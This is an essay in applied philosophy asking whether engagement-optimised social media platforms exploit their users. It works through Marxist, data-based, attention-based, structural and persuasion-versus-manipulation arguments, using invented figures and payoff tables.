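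Under Susser's own test, a platform exploits its users if it could offer the same benefits on better terms but refuses to, and users accept the offer only because they lack decent alternatives. Without the second condition, nearly every profitable business would count as exploitative, since a bakery with healthy profits could also cut its prices. Because of that condition, the size of a platform's profits is not enough to establish whether it is exploiting anyone.

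### Watching as unpaid work

Dallas Smythe, a Canadian communications scholar, made the more radical complaint that audiences work for advertisers without being paid. His argument builds on Karl Marx, who held that workers spend part of the day producing goods worth as much as their wages and the rest producing surplus value, which the employer keeps. Marx thought this was exploitation because workers own no factories or land and so have to accept such terms or starve.

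Smythe argued that commercial broadcasters sell audiences, which advertisers buy by the thousand, specified by traits such as age, income and family size. He compared the programmes to the "free lunch" that saloons once gave away to keep people drinking. In return, he argued, audiences do the work of learning which brands to buy. They also supply most of the equipment. Smythe calculated that in 1975 Canadian audiences bore costs about three times those of the country's broadcasters and cable companies combined.

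The media theorist Christian Fuchs applies the argument to social media. As Fuchs, in *The Digital Labour Theory of Value and Karl Marx*, puts it, the longer people spend on Facebook, the more data they generate for sale and the more adverts the company can show them. If they all left, it would have nothing to sell. Sørensen (2024), in *Value and Productive Labour in the Era of Digital Technologies*, a survey of the debate, quotes Fuchs's conclusion that users are "infinitely exploited" in monetary terms. This follows from Marx's formula:

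rate of exploitation = surplus value ÷ wages

If an employer pays $100 in wages and keeps $50 of surplus value, the rate of exploitation is 50 per cent. As wages approach zero, the rate rises without limit.

Even if the rate of exploitation is infinite, the amount taken from each user can be tiny. According to Sørensen, Adam Arvidsson and Elanor Colleoni divided Facebook's profits among its users and found that the company made $0.70 a year from each. The calculation dates from 2012, when Facebook was a much smaller business, but the same objection applies to larger sums. Fuchs replied that profits reflect prices, which can differ from a product's value, whereas exploitation happens in production, before anything is sold. This reply protects the theory, but if profits are not evidence of how much a platform has taken from its users, it is hard to see what would be.

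The formula also counts only money, so it leaves out compensation in kind. A farmhand who gets a house and meals but no cash is still compensated for the work, and the user in the earlier example gets a service worth $280.

A more basic objection is that Marx's theory seems to require labour to be the only source of value, an idea most economists gave up after the 1870s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this idea provides no satisfactory way of comparing skilled with unskilled work and cannot explain why undeveloped land has a price. Robert Paul Wolff showed that a formally identical theory could be built with corn in place of labour, in which capitalists would exploit corn. Arvidsson and Colleoni (2012), in *Value in the Information Economy and on the Internet*, also argue that the value users create on social media has little to do with the time they spend. A joke written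 in ten seconds may reach far more people than a video that took a weekend to make.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to defend the charge of exploitation without relying on the labour theory of value. He argued that it is enough that workers create the product and the capitalist takes part of what it is worth, even if their labour is not what gives it value. This version fits platforms better, since users write the posts and do the watching. But engineers and data analysts also help to make what advertisers buy, and the media scholar Göran Bolin, whom Sørensen cites, thinks that the statisticians, not the viewers, do the work.

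Cohen's version still requires some compulsion. Fuchs finds it in platforms' monopoly power and in the threat of missing out socially, for example by not hearing about a friend's party. These pressures are real, but much weaker than the threat of hunger.

Some Marxists object that only people who earn wages can be exploited in Marx's sense. Fuchs rightly replies that slavery and much housework are unpaid too, and nobody should conclude that slaves were not exploited. This shows that unpaid work can be exploited, but not that watching videos is work. In *Dallas Smythe Reloaded*, Fuchs calls the entire planet a capitalist factory. Edward Comor objects that if exploitation is everywhere, the concept no longer distinguishes anything. Sørensen agrees with Comor but defends a narrower claim, that using digital media is productive labour because it helps to produce targeted advertising space.

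Susser rejects Marx's theory of value but keeps its underlying idea that a company can wrongly take something from people to enrich others. Critics who follow him don't need to decide whether scrolling is labour, but they must identify what users contribute and show that it deserves a better return. They usually argue that this contribution is data.

### Why one person's data gives a weak complaint

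Benn and Lazar define exploitation as intentionally taking advantage of a significant imbalance in knowledge, power or resources to get someone to agree, apparently voluntarily, to terms they would reject on a more equal footing. The imbalance has to affect the bargain. For example, Google is far more powerful than any engineer it wants to hire, but an engineer with several other good offers can negotiate with it on equal terms.

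Benn and Lazar think that an individual user has a weak complaint about data, even though platforms know more than their users and have more power. They first question whether the data belongs to the user. A record that someone watched a video to the end is about the viewer, the video and the service that showed it, and it would not exist without all three. They therefore treat ordinary behavioural data as part of the surplus that user and platform create together, rather than as property that the user brings to the deal.

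The platform could still be taking too much of that surplus. Benn and Lazar compare the platform to an art collector who recognises a masterpiece in someone's home and buys it for next to nothing because the owner doesn't know its value. The collector exploits the owner. But a masterpiece is valuable by itself, whereas one person's data is almost worthless, because a company needs data from vast numbers of people to make useful predictions.

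Benn and Lazar think a jigsaw is a better comparison. Millions of people each own one piece of a valuable puzzle, and many others own copies of each piece. A collector buys a full set without telling the sellers what it will be worth, then puts it together, which takes a lot of money and ingenuity. They do not find this obviously exploitative. Suppose the puzzle has a million pieces, costs $6 million to assemble and sells for $10 million (again, invented figures). Even if the collector gave the sellers all the profit, each would get only $4. A seller who held out for more would get nothing, because the collector could buy the same piece from somebody else.

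The jigsaw comparison works well for the data that companies use to train their predictive models. Benn and Lazar cite an estimate that a sample of a fifth of the population may be enough for this, so one person's refusal makes no difference. The comparison works less well for the data that companies use to target a particular person. To predict what Anna will click on, a platform needs some information about Anna, and nobody else's data can replace it. Benn and Lazar reply in part that basic details users cannot avoid sharing, such as their type of device and browser, may be enough for targeting. But a feed like X's uses each person's history of likes and replies, which suggests that an individual's data has some value to the platform, though very little without everyone else's.

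Benn and Lazar also point out that free services are open to people who could not afford a subscription. This is an advantage over charging everyone $280 and a reason to be careful about abolishing advertising, but it does not show that the terms are fair. Sweatshop jobs also go mainly to people who badly need them, yet the usual complaint is that the owner could pay more. Benn and Lazar think users' complaint about unfair terms becomes much stronger when they make it as a group, since together they are indispensable.

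### Whether attention is different

These arguments concern data, which helps advertisers choose whom to reach, but advertisers mainly pay for the chance that somebody will see an advert. *Toward a Political Economy of ‘Audience Labour’* criticises recent theories of digital labour for neglecting this and concentrating on the content users make and the data companies gather about them. The distinction matters because an hour of attention given to one company is no longer available to another, whereas the same data, such as a date of birth, can be given to many.

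One person's attention is also worth something by itself. A user who brings in 15 cents a day, as in the earlier example of adverts placed between posts, brings in about $55 a year. If the user leaves, the platform loses most of that, though perhaps not all, because some advertisers will pay to reach someone similar. Attention is interchangeable in this way, but so are many valuable things. Benn and Lazar remark that a bucket of oil, unlike one person's data, has value even apart from the rest of the oil. In that respect, an hour of someone's attention is more like oil than data.

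The objection about joint production is weaker too, since a platform does not help to create the hours in a person's day. It does help to make them saleable, because few people would open an app that contained only adverts. Much of the time people spend on a feed is also what they came for. A theatregoer gives up three hours as well as the price of the ticket, but nobody regards the hours as part of the payment. What the user gives in exchange is better understood as the time spent on adverts, plus any time the user did not really want to spend.

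Jhally and Livant's essay about television, *Watching as Working*, emphasises unwanted viewing. People readily say that they watch some programmes they don't particularly want to see. Jhally and Livant think that viewers, though formally free to switch off, often feel compelled to continue, and that broadcasters extract this "extra" watching from them. A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement may extract unwanted time more effectively, although time spent on the app does not show how much of it was unwanted.

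A critic who appeals to attention can therefore answer most of what Benn and Lazar say about data. But this appeal shows only that users contribute something valuable, not that they get too little for it. The user who gains $240 from the service while earning the platform $70 in advertising contributes attention and still gets a good deal. The appeal to attention also doesn't affect the point about poorer users, since they have as many hours in the day as anyone else.

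Exchanging attention for a service is unusual because nobody fixes the amount in advance, whereas a shopper sees the price before deciding to buy. Someone who opens an app for ten minutes has not agreed to spend forty, yet the platform has designed the ranking to lengthen the visit, and it earns more the longer the visit lasts. A defender could compare this with a taxi, whose passenger agrees to a running meter and can get out at any corner. The comparison is fair if users can stop scrolling as easily as a passenger can stop the cab. If they cannot, the platform has gained the extra half-hour because they find it hard to stop, and the complaint about an unfair deal depends on the complaint about vulnerability.

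## The claim that the wrong lies in the market and its incentives

A user who wants better terms from a platform has little to bargain with. If someone who brings in $55 a year in advertising threatened to leave, a company with 100 million such users would risk losing $55 out of $5.5 billion. If ten million users threatened to leave together, the company would risk $550 million and would probably listen. Some critics conclude that the attention economy wrongs its users mainly through how the whole market is organised, and that studying one user's dealings with one platform misses most of the problem.

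### What users create together

Benn and Lazar doubt that an individual has much of a complaint about data, but they think that users as a group have a good one. They start from a familiar question in political philosophy about how a society should divide the surplus that people create by cooperating. Users of online services create such a surplus, because the companies could do nothing without their combined data, even though no single person's data matters much.

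Benn and Lazar count wealth, knowledge and power as parts of this surplus. The wealth goes mostly to the companies' owners and employees, while users mainly get access to the services. Governments can tax some of it back, but the companies are good at avoiding taxes and mobilising the public to resist them.

What technology companies know about people could serve many public purposes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, their records of people's locations and contacts might have helped show how the virus was spreading, but elected governments could use them only on the companies' terms. This left executives at Apple and Google to decide how to weigh privacy against public health.

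Benn and Lazar worry most about the power companies hold. They argue that companies have unilateral control over the "means of prediction", a phrase adapted from the legal scholar Julie Cohen that echoes Marx's "means of production". Just as Marx's workers own no factories, users lack the models and pooled records that make their data useful. Without these, someone who downloaded a complete history of their own likes could do almost nothing with it.

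On this account, users put up with the arrangement because they can't coordinate. Suppose people can share everything with a company in return for a small reward, share only the minimum its service needs to run, or stay away. Once enough people share everything, the company can infer nearly as much about cautious users from the minimum as it would learn if they shared everything. Cautious users then give up the reward for almost no protection, so they may as well share everything too. Each person's choice is sensible, but together they give the company power they might have refused if they had decided as a group.

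Benn and Lazar add that the technology itself makes coordination harder. Companies know how their systems work and users don't. Personalised feeds show people different things, which leaves them with fewer shared facts to organise around. Companies also present every problem as a matter of individual choice, so people who dislike how a service treats them look for a setting to change rather than for allies, and many give up and click "agree".

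The point about personalisation is the weakest of these. Benn and Lazar acknowledge that some researchers doubt whether feeds enclose people in separate bubbles, and campaigners have used social media to organise movements. The point about secrecy is stronger, but disclosure alone would not solve the problem. X's code is now public and shows how much weight a reply carries, but users cannot change that weight.

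Benn and Lazar define exploitation as taking advantage of an imbalance to get terms that the other side would otherwise reject, and they conclude that companies exploit users as a group in this sense. The companies understand what the pooled data is worth and can act deliberately. Users mostly don't understand its worth and can't act deliberately as a group. If they could, they would demand more control and a larger share of the value.

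### The same argument about attention

This argument is about data, and it changes when applied to attention, because one person's attention does have some value to a platform. The user's weakness must therefore come from the fact that the change they want would affect everybody. A platform generally ranks posts for all its users with the same weights, so someone who wants replies to count for less is asking the company to change the feeds of 100 million people, which it won't do for $55.

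The claims about knowledge and power apply easily to recommender systems. A platform learns what holds people's attention, and by setting the weights it influences what millions of them notice. In the earlier example, raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 moved a complaint about parking above a holiday photograph. This is trivial for one user, but across a country the same change could affect which subjects people argue about and what authors choose to write.

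The coordination problem is different for attention than for data. Refusing to share data achieves little, but a person who closes the app gets that time back, while losing the company of everyone who stays. Users may then be in a collective trap, in which people use a product because others do, though many would prefer that nobody used it.

### The attention economy as a noxious market

Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, apply a test from the political philosopher Debra Satz rather than examining how platforms and users divide the gains. Satz calls a market noxious if it is "toxic to important human values". Defenders of markets usually praise them for producing good outcomes and leaving everyone free to choose, so the test covers whether a particular market does serious harm and whether the people in it are really in a position to choose. A market that does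 badly enough on any one of the test's four criteria can be noxious.

| Criterion | A standard example | What Castro and Pham say about the attention economy |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme harm to individuals | A market that leaves some people destitute | It contributes to anxiety, depression and loneliness |
| Harm to society | Buying and selling votes | It feeds extremism and erodes the shared experience that democratic debate needs |
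| Weakened agency | Treating young children or addicts as competent buyers | App designers build habits that bypass users' judgement |
| Vulnerability, in the narrow sense of urgent needs that leave no room to bargain | Sweatshop labour | People can hardly work or socialise without the apps |

Castro and Pham's evidence of harm to individuals comes mainly from the psychologist Jean Twenge's data on American teenagers, whose loneliness and depression rose sharply from about 2011. They also cite a few studies of adults and students. In one, people assigned to give up Facebook for a week were 55 per cent less likely to feel stressed. But they concede that social media may benefit older people. If so, the market in attention may meet the criterion for teenagers but not for older people.

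Some of their evidence of harm to society has more to do with the internet than with feeds. They discuss the man who murdered about 50 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. He frequented 8chan, a message board whose operators prided themselves on free expression. Extremists can find each other on a message board without any system that predicts what will hold their attention. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, provides better evidence. He said that watch time was the priority there and that everything else was considered a distraction.

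Castro and Pham also compare social media with American talk radio, which flourished after a rule on balanced broadcasting lapsed in 1987. Its hosts won loyal audiences with partisan, entertaining commentary, and advertisers paid to reach those audiences. The comparison helps the structural critic's case because the same business model produced similar material in both media. It also suggests that recommender systems are not essential to the problem, although Castro and Pham think a radio is much easier to switch off than social media.

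Their main evidence of weakened agency is Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014), a popular guide for app designers. Eyal recommends combining variable rewards with notifications that prompt users to open the app and requests that they contribute something of their own, such as a photograph, which makes them more likely to return. The book is good evidence of what designers were trying to do, but weaker evidence of how their designs affected users. Eyal reports that 79 per cent of smartphone owners check their phones within 15 minutes of waking, but that figure presumably includes some people who are turning off an alarm.

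The evidence of vulnerability is mixed too. By 2015, 97 per cent of American pupils in their last year of school used social media, and one teenager told Twenge that people who didn't would miss out on plans. Castro and Pham also point to business conducted on WhatsApp and WeChat. Much of this is messaging, which doesn't require a ranked feed. The criterion counts against engagement-optimised feeds mainly where a company ties messaging to the feed, so that someone who opens Facebook to answer a wedding invitation has to see the feed first.

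The attention economy may be noxious without being exploitative. A citizen who sells a vote for a good price might have no complaint against the buyer, because the sale harms other citizens. The first two criteria can therefore justify restricting a market even if nobody in it takes unfair advantage of anybody else. Only the two criteria about agency and vulnerability bear directly on exploitation, and they again raise the question of how much control users have.

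### Why advertising rewards time

Bhargava and Velasquez, who think platforms exploit users by addicting them, also make the structural point that a cigarette company doesn't need its customers to smoke. If someone bought a packet every day and used the cigarettes to build model bridges, the company would earn just as much. Similarly, a streaming service funded by subscriptions earns the same from someone who watches one film a month as from someone who watches all night, and the light user may cost it less in royalties and bandwidth. But a platform that sells advertising earns more the longer each person stays.

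Suppose a streaming service charges $15 a month, while a social media platform earns 10 cents per hour of use by showing 20 adverts at $5 per thousand. (These figures, like those below, are invented.) If a customer's use rises from 10 hours a month to 60, the streaming service still earns $15, but the platform earns $6 instead of $1.

Businesses that sell products or subscriptions also depend on use, though less directly than advertising platforms do. Few people would buy cigarettes for thirty years without smoking them, and subscribers who hardly watch anything tend to cancel. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that streaming services also play the next episode automatically. Castro and Pham likewise find habit-forming designs, to a lesser degree, on sites that don't rely mainly on advertising, such as LinkedIn and Academia.edu. A subscription business needs enough use to secure the next payment,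 so advertising strengthens an incentive that other businesses share. But when a subscriber who has already decided to renew watches for another hour, the streaming service gains nothing, while an advertising platform would earn its usual 10 cents.

### Two platforms and the same hours

A platform with an incentive to keep people online longer can still choose to earn a little less and let them log off sooner, but competition makes that choice harder.

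Suppose two platforms each get a billion hours of use a year, worth $100 million at 10 cents an hour. Each can maximise engagement or show restraint, perhaps by giving more weight to what users say they value. Maximising costs $10 million in extra engineering. If only one platform maximises, it takes 400 million hours, worth $40 million, from the other. If both do, neither gains hours from the other.

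| | B shows restraint | B maximises engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | A earns $100m, B earns $100m | A earns $60m, B earns $130m |
| **A maximises engagement** | A earns $130m, B earns $60m | A earns $90m, B earns $90m |

If B holds back, A earns $130 million by maximising and $100 million by holding back. If B maximises, A earns $90 million by maximising and $60 million by holding back. Whatever B does, A earns more by maximising, and the same is true for B. Both therefore maximise and earn $90 million each, although they would have earned $100 million each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It requires no greed beyond preferring more profit to less, and replacing A's chief executive would not change the payoffs.

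In this version the platforms also lose by competing, so they should welcome a rule that binds them both. But maximising may take time from sleep and other pastimes as well as from the other app. Suppose each platform that maximises gains an extra 250 million hours this way, worth $25 million to it. When both maximise, each then earns $115 million, more than if both showed restraint, so only users have a reason to want the outcome changed.

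The table describes a single choice, whereas real platforms meet again every year. With the original figures, a platform that broke a tacit truce would gain $30 million in the first year and lose $10 million in every year after that, once its rival had retaliated. If δ is what a dollar next year is worth today, breaking the truce doesn't pay when

10 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 30, that is, when δ ≥ 0.75

Most companies value next year's dollar at more than 75 cents, so two patient platforms could hold back without a law forcing them to. But each would need to see what the other was doing, and most ranking formulas are secret. A newcomer with no users to lose would also have little reason to hold back. The trap is therefore most realistic in a market with many rivals, or one that new firms can enter.

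Hannes Kuch, in *The market, competition, and structural exploitation*, makes a similar argument about markets in general. He thinks that competitors end up seeking the highest profit they can get, even if they began with modest goals, because anyone who settles for less may fall behind and be unable to invest. Eventually a desperate firm tries to take unfair advantage of someone, and its rivals feel pressure to follow. Kuch wants to explain how a market can weaken the ordinary moral scruples of people who enter it, so he does not assume that people in business start out selfish.

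### Too much competition or too little

Many economists would draw the opposite lesson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a neoclassical definition on which an employer exploits a worker, or any other input, by paying less than that input adds to the value of what the business produces. This can't happen under perfect competition, because rivals would bid the payment up. Suppose a platform earns 10 cents from an hour of someone's attention and spends 2 cents providing the service. A rival could show fewer adverts, or pay users a cent or two, and still make a profit. Other rivals could then make better offers, until users had most of the 8 cents. If this doesn't happen, it's probably because people can't switch without losing touch with their friends.

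The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a definition shouldn't settle whether competitive markets can exploit people, though it finds it plausible that competition removes some causes of exploitation, such as monopoly. Kuch goes further and says that relying on competition here "sets the fox to guard the geese". One of his examples is the cheap printer that needs expensive ink. More competition between manufacturers will not help much if shoppers compare printer prices and forget the ink.

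Feeds may be like printers in this respect. If people choose apps according to their reflective preferences, meaning what they want on consideration, a platform that wastes their evenings will lose them to a better one. The payoff table assumes instead that they open whichever app is most absorbing at that moment, in which case the better platform will lose. If enough people chose reflectively, maximising engagement would reduce the time they spent on the platform, and restraint would be the profitable choice.

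The two diagnoses can also both be right, because platforms compete over different things. They may face too little competition over how many adverts they show and how much data they take, since users can't bring their friends to a rival, but too much over users' time, since rival apps are one tap away. The first problem is more likely on networks of friends, and the second on feeds of strangers' videos. Breaking up a large company might therefore give users better terms while increasing competition for their time.

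Benn and Lazar think that some of the reforms they want can currently come only from the technology companies, and only while those companies are large enough to stifle competition that leads to a race to the bottom. They call this an impasse because it leaves the public dependent on the firms whose power they object to.

Judging by the payoff table, size would help only in some circumstances. If maximising only moved hours between A and B, a company that owned both would choose restraint, because it would earn $200 million by showing restraint on both and $180 million by maximising on both. But if maximising also took hours from sleep, the same company would earn $230 million by maximising, so it would maximise even without a rival.

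### What makes exploitation structural

None of this yet shows that users are exploited. The table shows that platforms are under pressure to increase engagement, but it could also describe two comedy clubs under pressure to find funnier acts. A structural critic still has to explain what is wrong with what the market rewards.

*Exploitation and Unjust Structures*, which proposes an account of "systemic exploitation", objects that applied philosophers often define exploitation by looking at a single transaction, and so treat the surrounding injustice as irrelevant to why exploitation is wrong. Gray (2020) had already argued in *Rethinking Micro-level Exploitation* that such theories can't take workplace exploitation seriously as a moral wrong, and that philosophers should look for a structural theory instead.

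Maeve McKeown's *Global Structural Exploitation* (2016) defines exploitation as structural when social systems limit the options of disadvantaged groups in ways that benefit more powerful ones. This definition fits sweatshops better than social media, whose users include billionaires and heads of government. A critic could apply it to particular groups, such as children from poor families who have few other ways to spend their time, but not to users in general.

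Gabriel Wollner's definition fits platforms more closely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a structure exploits when someone's position in it means they have to take unfair advantage of others to maximise revenue. Platform A is in that position if maximising engagement takes unfair advantage of users. But the unfairness has to come from something other than that position, such as users' weak self-control or the terms of the deal.

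The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises doubts about whether a structure can be an exploiter. An exploiter benefits from the exploitation, which a set of rules and incentives can't do. It is more accurate to say that the market gives companies the opportunity and motive, and the companies do the exploiting.

Zwolinski (2011), in *Structural Exploitation*, thinks that background injustice should play "fairly little" part in judging whether a firm exploits anyone. He is writing about sweatshops, which typically did not cause their workers' poverty and which offer them something better than they had. Most firms offer those workers nothing, and it would be strange to blame these firms less than the sweatshops. A defender of platforms could say the same about a lonely person whom a feed cheers up a little, since the company did not make them lonely and most other businesses do nothing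 for them.

### Whether users can be a party to the deal

Users each accepted the companies' terms alone, and never met, voted or appointed anyone to negotiate. The exchange that Benn and Lazar describe, with users on one side and companies on the other, therefore did not take place. Benn and Lazar acknowledge that users accepted the terms "by accident and without coordination", but it is odd to call something done by accident an agreement.

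Wollner (2019), in *Anonymous exploitation*, offers one answer by arguing that the exploiter, the exploited or both can be groups that are unable to act as a unit. A simpler answer is to compare users to workers in a factory without a union. Each worker signs a separate contract, but they would get better wages if they bargained together. Users can be in the same position. Each has a separate deal with the platform, and we need to refer to the group only to describe the better deal that each could have had.

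This test is too broad, since a bakery's customers could also get better terms by bargaining together. Benn and Lazar therefore need a reason why users are entitled to better terms. They say that self-governing communities have a presumptive right to decide how to divide a surplus that their members jointly create. That is a plausible basis for taxing or regulating platforms, but it also applies to bakeries. Platforms differ from bakeries in that their surplus includes knowledge and power, while a bakery's sales give it little influence over what its customers read or talk about.

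It is also somewhat unclear who the group is. A platform's users live in many countries, and no single community has authority over them all. Some want fewer adverts, some want a chronological feed, and some are happy with what they have. A negotiator who won restraint on behalf of all users would make the feed worse for those who are happy with it now.

### Who is to blame

A company in A's position can offer two excuses. If it alone showed restraint, its profit would fall from $90 million to $60 million. Its restraint would also do its users little good, because many of them would spend the time on B instead.

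The second excuse is weaker, because a drug dealer can also say that his customers would buy elsewhere. The first depends on what the company stands to lose. Kuch stresses that people in business often risk their livelihoods, which may be true of a new app with three months' money left but not of a platform that would still make $60 million. He argues that even a firm far ahead of its rivals has reason to extend its lead, but accepts that on a strict view of individual duty this pressure doesn't clear anyone of blame.

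Both excuses also assume that the company had no part in shaping the market. Wenner and Gray (2026), in *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory*, argue that powerful firms often help to create the conditions they later profit from, which they call "stage setting". A tow-truck driver who overcharges a stranded motorist did not cause the breakdown. But a multinational may lobby against protections for workers, then hire people who have to accept its terms because they lack those protections. Wenner and Gray cite American business groups that warned China against a proposed labour law, whose final version protected workers less. The money saved on wages then helps to pay for more lobbying, which maintains the firms' advantage.

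This is a good reply to Zwolinski where the facts support it. Asking only whether workers are better off with the job than without it takes their lack of better options as given, when the firm may have helped to cause it. But Wenner and Gray discuss sweatshops and drug trials, and a critic of platforms would need comparable evidence about platforms. Castro and Pham note that when Mark Zuckerberg called for regulation of social media in 2019, his proposal covered issues such as privacy and violent content but not the time people spend. This omission is suggestive at most, since few companies propose laws against their own source of income.

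Platforms help create competitive pressure through their design choices. When one platform introduces an endless feed and draws users' time away from its rivals, they come under pressure to copy it. The first company can't blame pressure that it created, while a small competitor that copies the feature to survive has a better excuse. Blame can therefore vary between firms in the same market, which an account based only on the market's structure would miss.

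An account that looked only at individual companies, by contrast, could condemn each platform for holding users against their better judgement, but it would struggle to explain why companies with different founders and products adopted such similar features. The two accounts fit together well if the market is objectionable because it keeps producing this conduct. Firms still have some freedom within that market. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whom Kuch quotes, points out that markets don't prevent anyone from offering gentler terms, and some platforms do give more weight than others to what users say they want.

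The combined account does not cover everything that troubles Benn and Lazar. If a platform shared its profits with its users and had a feed that was easy to stop scrolling, nobody could say that it played on their weaknesses or kept too much of the surplus. Its executives would still decide what 100 million people were likely to see each morning, though nobody had given them the authority. Benn and Lazar end by calling this a crisis of legitimacy, which seems a better name for it than exploitation.

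## The claim that feeds only persuade, and how to tell persuasion from exploitation

Even if platforms have too much power, they may do nothing wrong when they recommend a video. Defenders say a feed offers people things they will probably enjoy and are free to ignore. On this view, engagement is high because the offers are good, and what critics call exploitation is only persuasion, which gives people reasons or attractive options to weigh.

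### The case for the feed

In *You and the Algorithm*, Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, gave the industry's answer to its critics. He complained that works such as *The Social Dilemma* portray people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". In that documentary, engineers in a control room steer a teenage boy through his phone.

In the longer text that SmartCompany republished, Clegg compares a feed to a dinner that a couple make together. One partner picks the ingredients and the other decides what to cook with them. Similarly, users choose their friends, pages and groups, and Facebook's software puts the resulting posts in order. The comparison suited Facebook in 2021 better than it suits many feeds now, because TikTok and X fill much of the screen with posts by strangers, which their software selects as well as orders.

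A defender can accept this and still appeal to choice. Someone who orders a tasting menu lets the chef choose every dish, and nobody thinks the chef has overridden their will. People who open TikTok know roughly what they will get, and most come back the next day. If they like being surprised, not picking each video is hardly grounds for complaint.

Posts also have to be put in some order, but that doesn't show that platforms need to rank them for engagement. Clegg defends ranking by asking readers to imagine Netflix listing its whole catalogue alphabetically, and says that the average Facebook user has thousands of posts that could appear at any moment. Even Benn and Lazar agree that people would be lost online without some way to navigate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers a similar argument about influence in general. Passengers on a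 packed train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

Other media also sought attention long before feeds did. Clegg points out that newspaper subeditors have always known that emotive language and arresting pictures draw readers. Novelists end chapters where the book is hardest to put down. Benn and Lazar doubt that being addictive makes platforms much more manipulative than video games, although they allow that platforms may be better at it because they have so much information about each user. Philosophers had a similar argument about advertising long before social media. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Arrington, who argued in 1982 that advertisements very rarely manipulate anyone, and Michael Phillips, who concluded in 1997 that some do but that critics vastly overestimate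 their power.

Telling adults that a company is exploiting them when they say they are having a good time is somewhat condescending. According to City A.M.'s *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed*, Clegg warned people against the "false comfort" of believing that machines had simply manipulated them. *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User*, a reply in Tech Policy Press, objects that he assumes everyone is rational and able to make informed decisions. But this objection risks implying that if people can't be trusted to choose a video, they can't be trusted to vote either. Critics would do better to rely on what users themselves say when they look back on an evening's scrolling.

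Clegg also appealed to Facebook's record. In the text on SmartCompany, he says the company changed its ranking in 2018 to favour friends and family over pages, knowing that people would spend less time on the site. They spent 50 million fewer hours a day on it, and the company's market value fell by billions of dollars. That counts against the idea that Facebook would never give up engagement for anything else. But Facebook had well over a billion daily users, so the drop was small, averaging less than three minutes a day per person.

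Clegg and his critics mostly discuss feeds as a whole, but a platform could persuade someone with one post and exploit them with the next. The difference between persuasion and exploitation is easier to see in single recommendations.

### Four tests

The definition of persuasion suggests asking whether an influence gives someone reasons or uses a weakness. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe rational persuasion as offering reasons that a person can evaluate. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, adds that what moves people to act may not be a good reason. A patient with toothache has a good reason to visit a dentist who can stop the pain. If the dentist got through dental school by bribery and can't help, the patient only thinks there is a reason to go. Similarly, a false headline can make a reader think there is a reason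 to open an article.

Applied strictly, this test would count nearly every appeal to feeling as manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that graphic pictures of the effects of smoking may give a smoker no new information, and that dressing up for an interview gives an employer little evidence of what the candidate is like on other days. Few people would call either manipulative. The test can also be too lenient. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) discusses people who sincerely believe their conclusion but deliberately leave out a true fact because they suspect it would mislead their listener. Every reason they give may still be a good one.

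A critic can also ask who gains from an influence and who loses. That question matters to exploitation by definition but less to manipulation, although *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) characterises manipulation by incentives and harm as well as intent and covertness. Benn and Lazar think manipulation is more serious when it is more likely to succeed, and when the person ends up with something much worse than they would otherwise have chosen.

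Another test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. Benn and Lazar imagine an advert that comes with its real explanation, such as "your mouse hovered over this image on two separate occasions", and expect fewer people to click. Some platforms already offer explanations. Graff describes a case in which Facebook told a user that an advert for bath bombs had appeared because of the user's interest in haircare and personal care. Facebook didn't explain the advert's timing, which may be what makes an advert hard to resist.

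The disclosure test is flawed because its result depends partly on the company's reputation. In one study that Benn and Lazar cite, personalised adverts from trusted brands worked better when the brand was open about the personalisation. In another, openness from a company that people did not trust put them off. Some weaknesses also persist even when people are told about them. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, report that one of them has installed pop-ups that warn about screen time, and happily clicks "ignore" to go on scrolling.

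Finally, one can ask whether the person would, on reflection, approve of the influence. Patricia Greenspan suggests that approving of the result may not be enough, and that the person should also endorse the process that led to it. Someone whose friends cheered them up with a few white lies might well endorse both. Graff's related idea is that people's decisions should fit their longer-term commitments. In his example, Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. Her feed shows her photographs of friends at parties, which make her feel insecure, and then an advert for concert tickets. A concert is a good way to spend an evening, but if this keeps happening, Alice never learns French, and she may come to feel that her life isn't her own.

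Reflection is not a perfect test either, because a feed may help to form the person who reflects. In *Recommended Selves*, Etienne Brown (2025) argues that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do. Graff mentions an older case from moral philosophy, in which a wife was brought up to put her husband's wishes before her own and sincerely approves of doing so. Her approval doesn't settle whether the arrangement is good. A user's approval of a feed is better evidence, but it would be weaker if years on the feed had produced it.

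### Three recommendations to one person

Suppose Maya cooks most evenings, gets up at half past six for work, and gives £20 a month to a conservation charity she chose after weeks of thought. In one day her feed shows her a video about making dumplings, a funny clip at 1 a.m., and an appeal for famine relief with a photograph of a starving child. The system ranked the funny clip first because its model predicts that Maya will keep watching when she is tired.

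| Test | Dumpling video | Clip at 1 a.m. | Famine appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it offer reasons or use a weakness? | It offers something she can weigh | It uses her difficulty in stopping when tired | It gives a real reason, and the photograph upsets her |
| Who gains, and at whose cost? | Maya and the platform both gain | The platform gains and Maya loses sleep | The charity and the platform gain, and Maya gives £30 |
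| Would it work if she knew why she saw it? | Yes | Possibly | It depends why it appeared at that moment |
| Would she endorse it on reflection? | Yes | No | It depends on what she had already decided |

The dumpling video passes every test. An honest explanation, such as "you finished four videos about dough this week", would probably make her more eager to watch it. The platform earns advertising money while she learns to cook. Cookery magazines make money the same way, so a critic who objects to the video on these grounds must object to them too.

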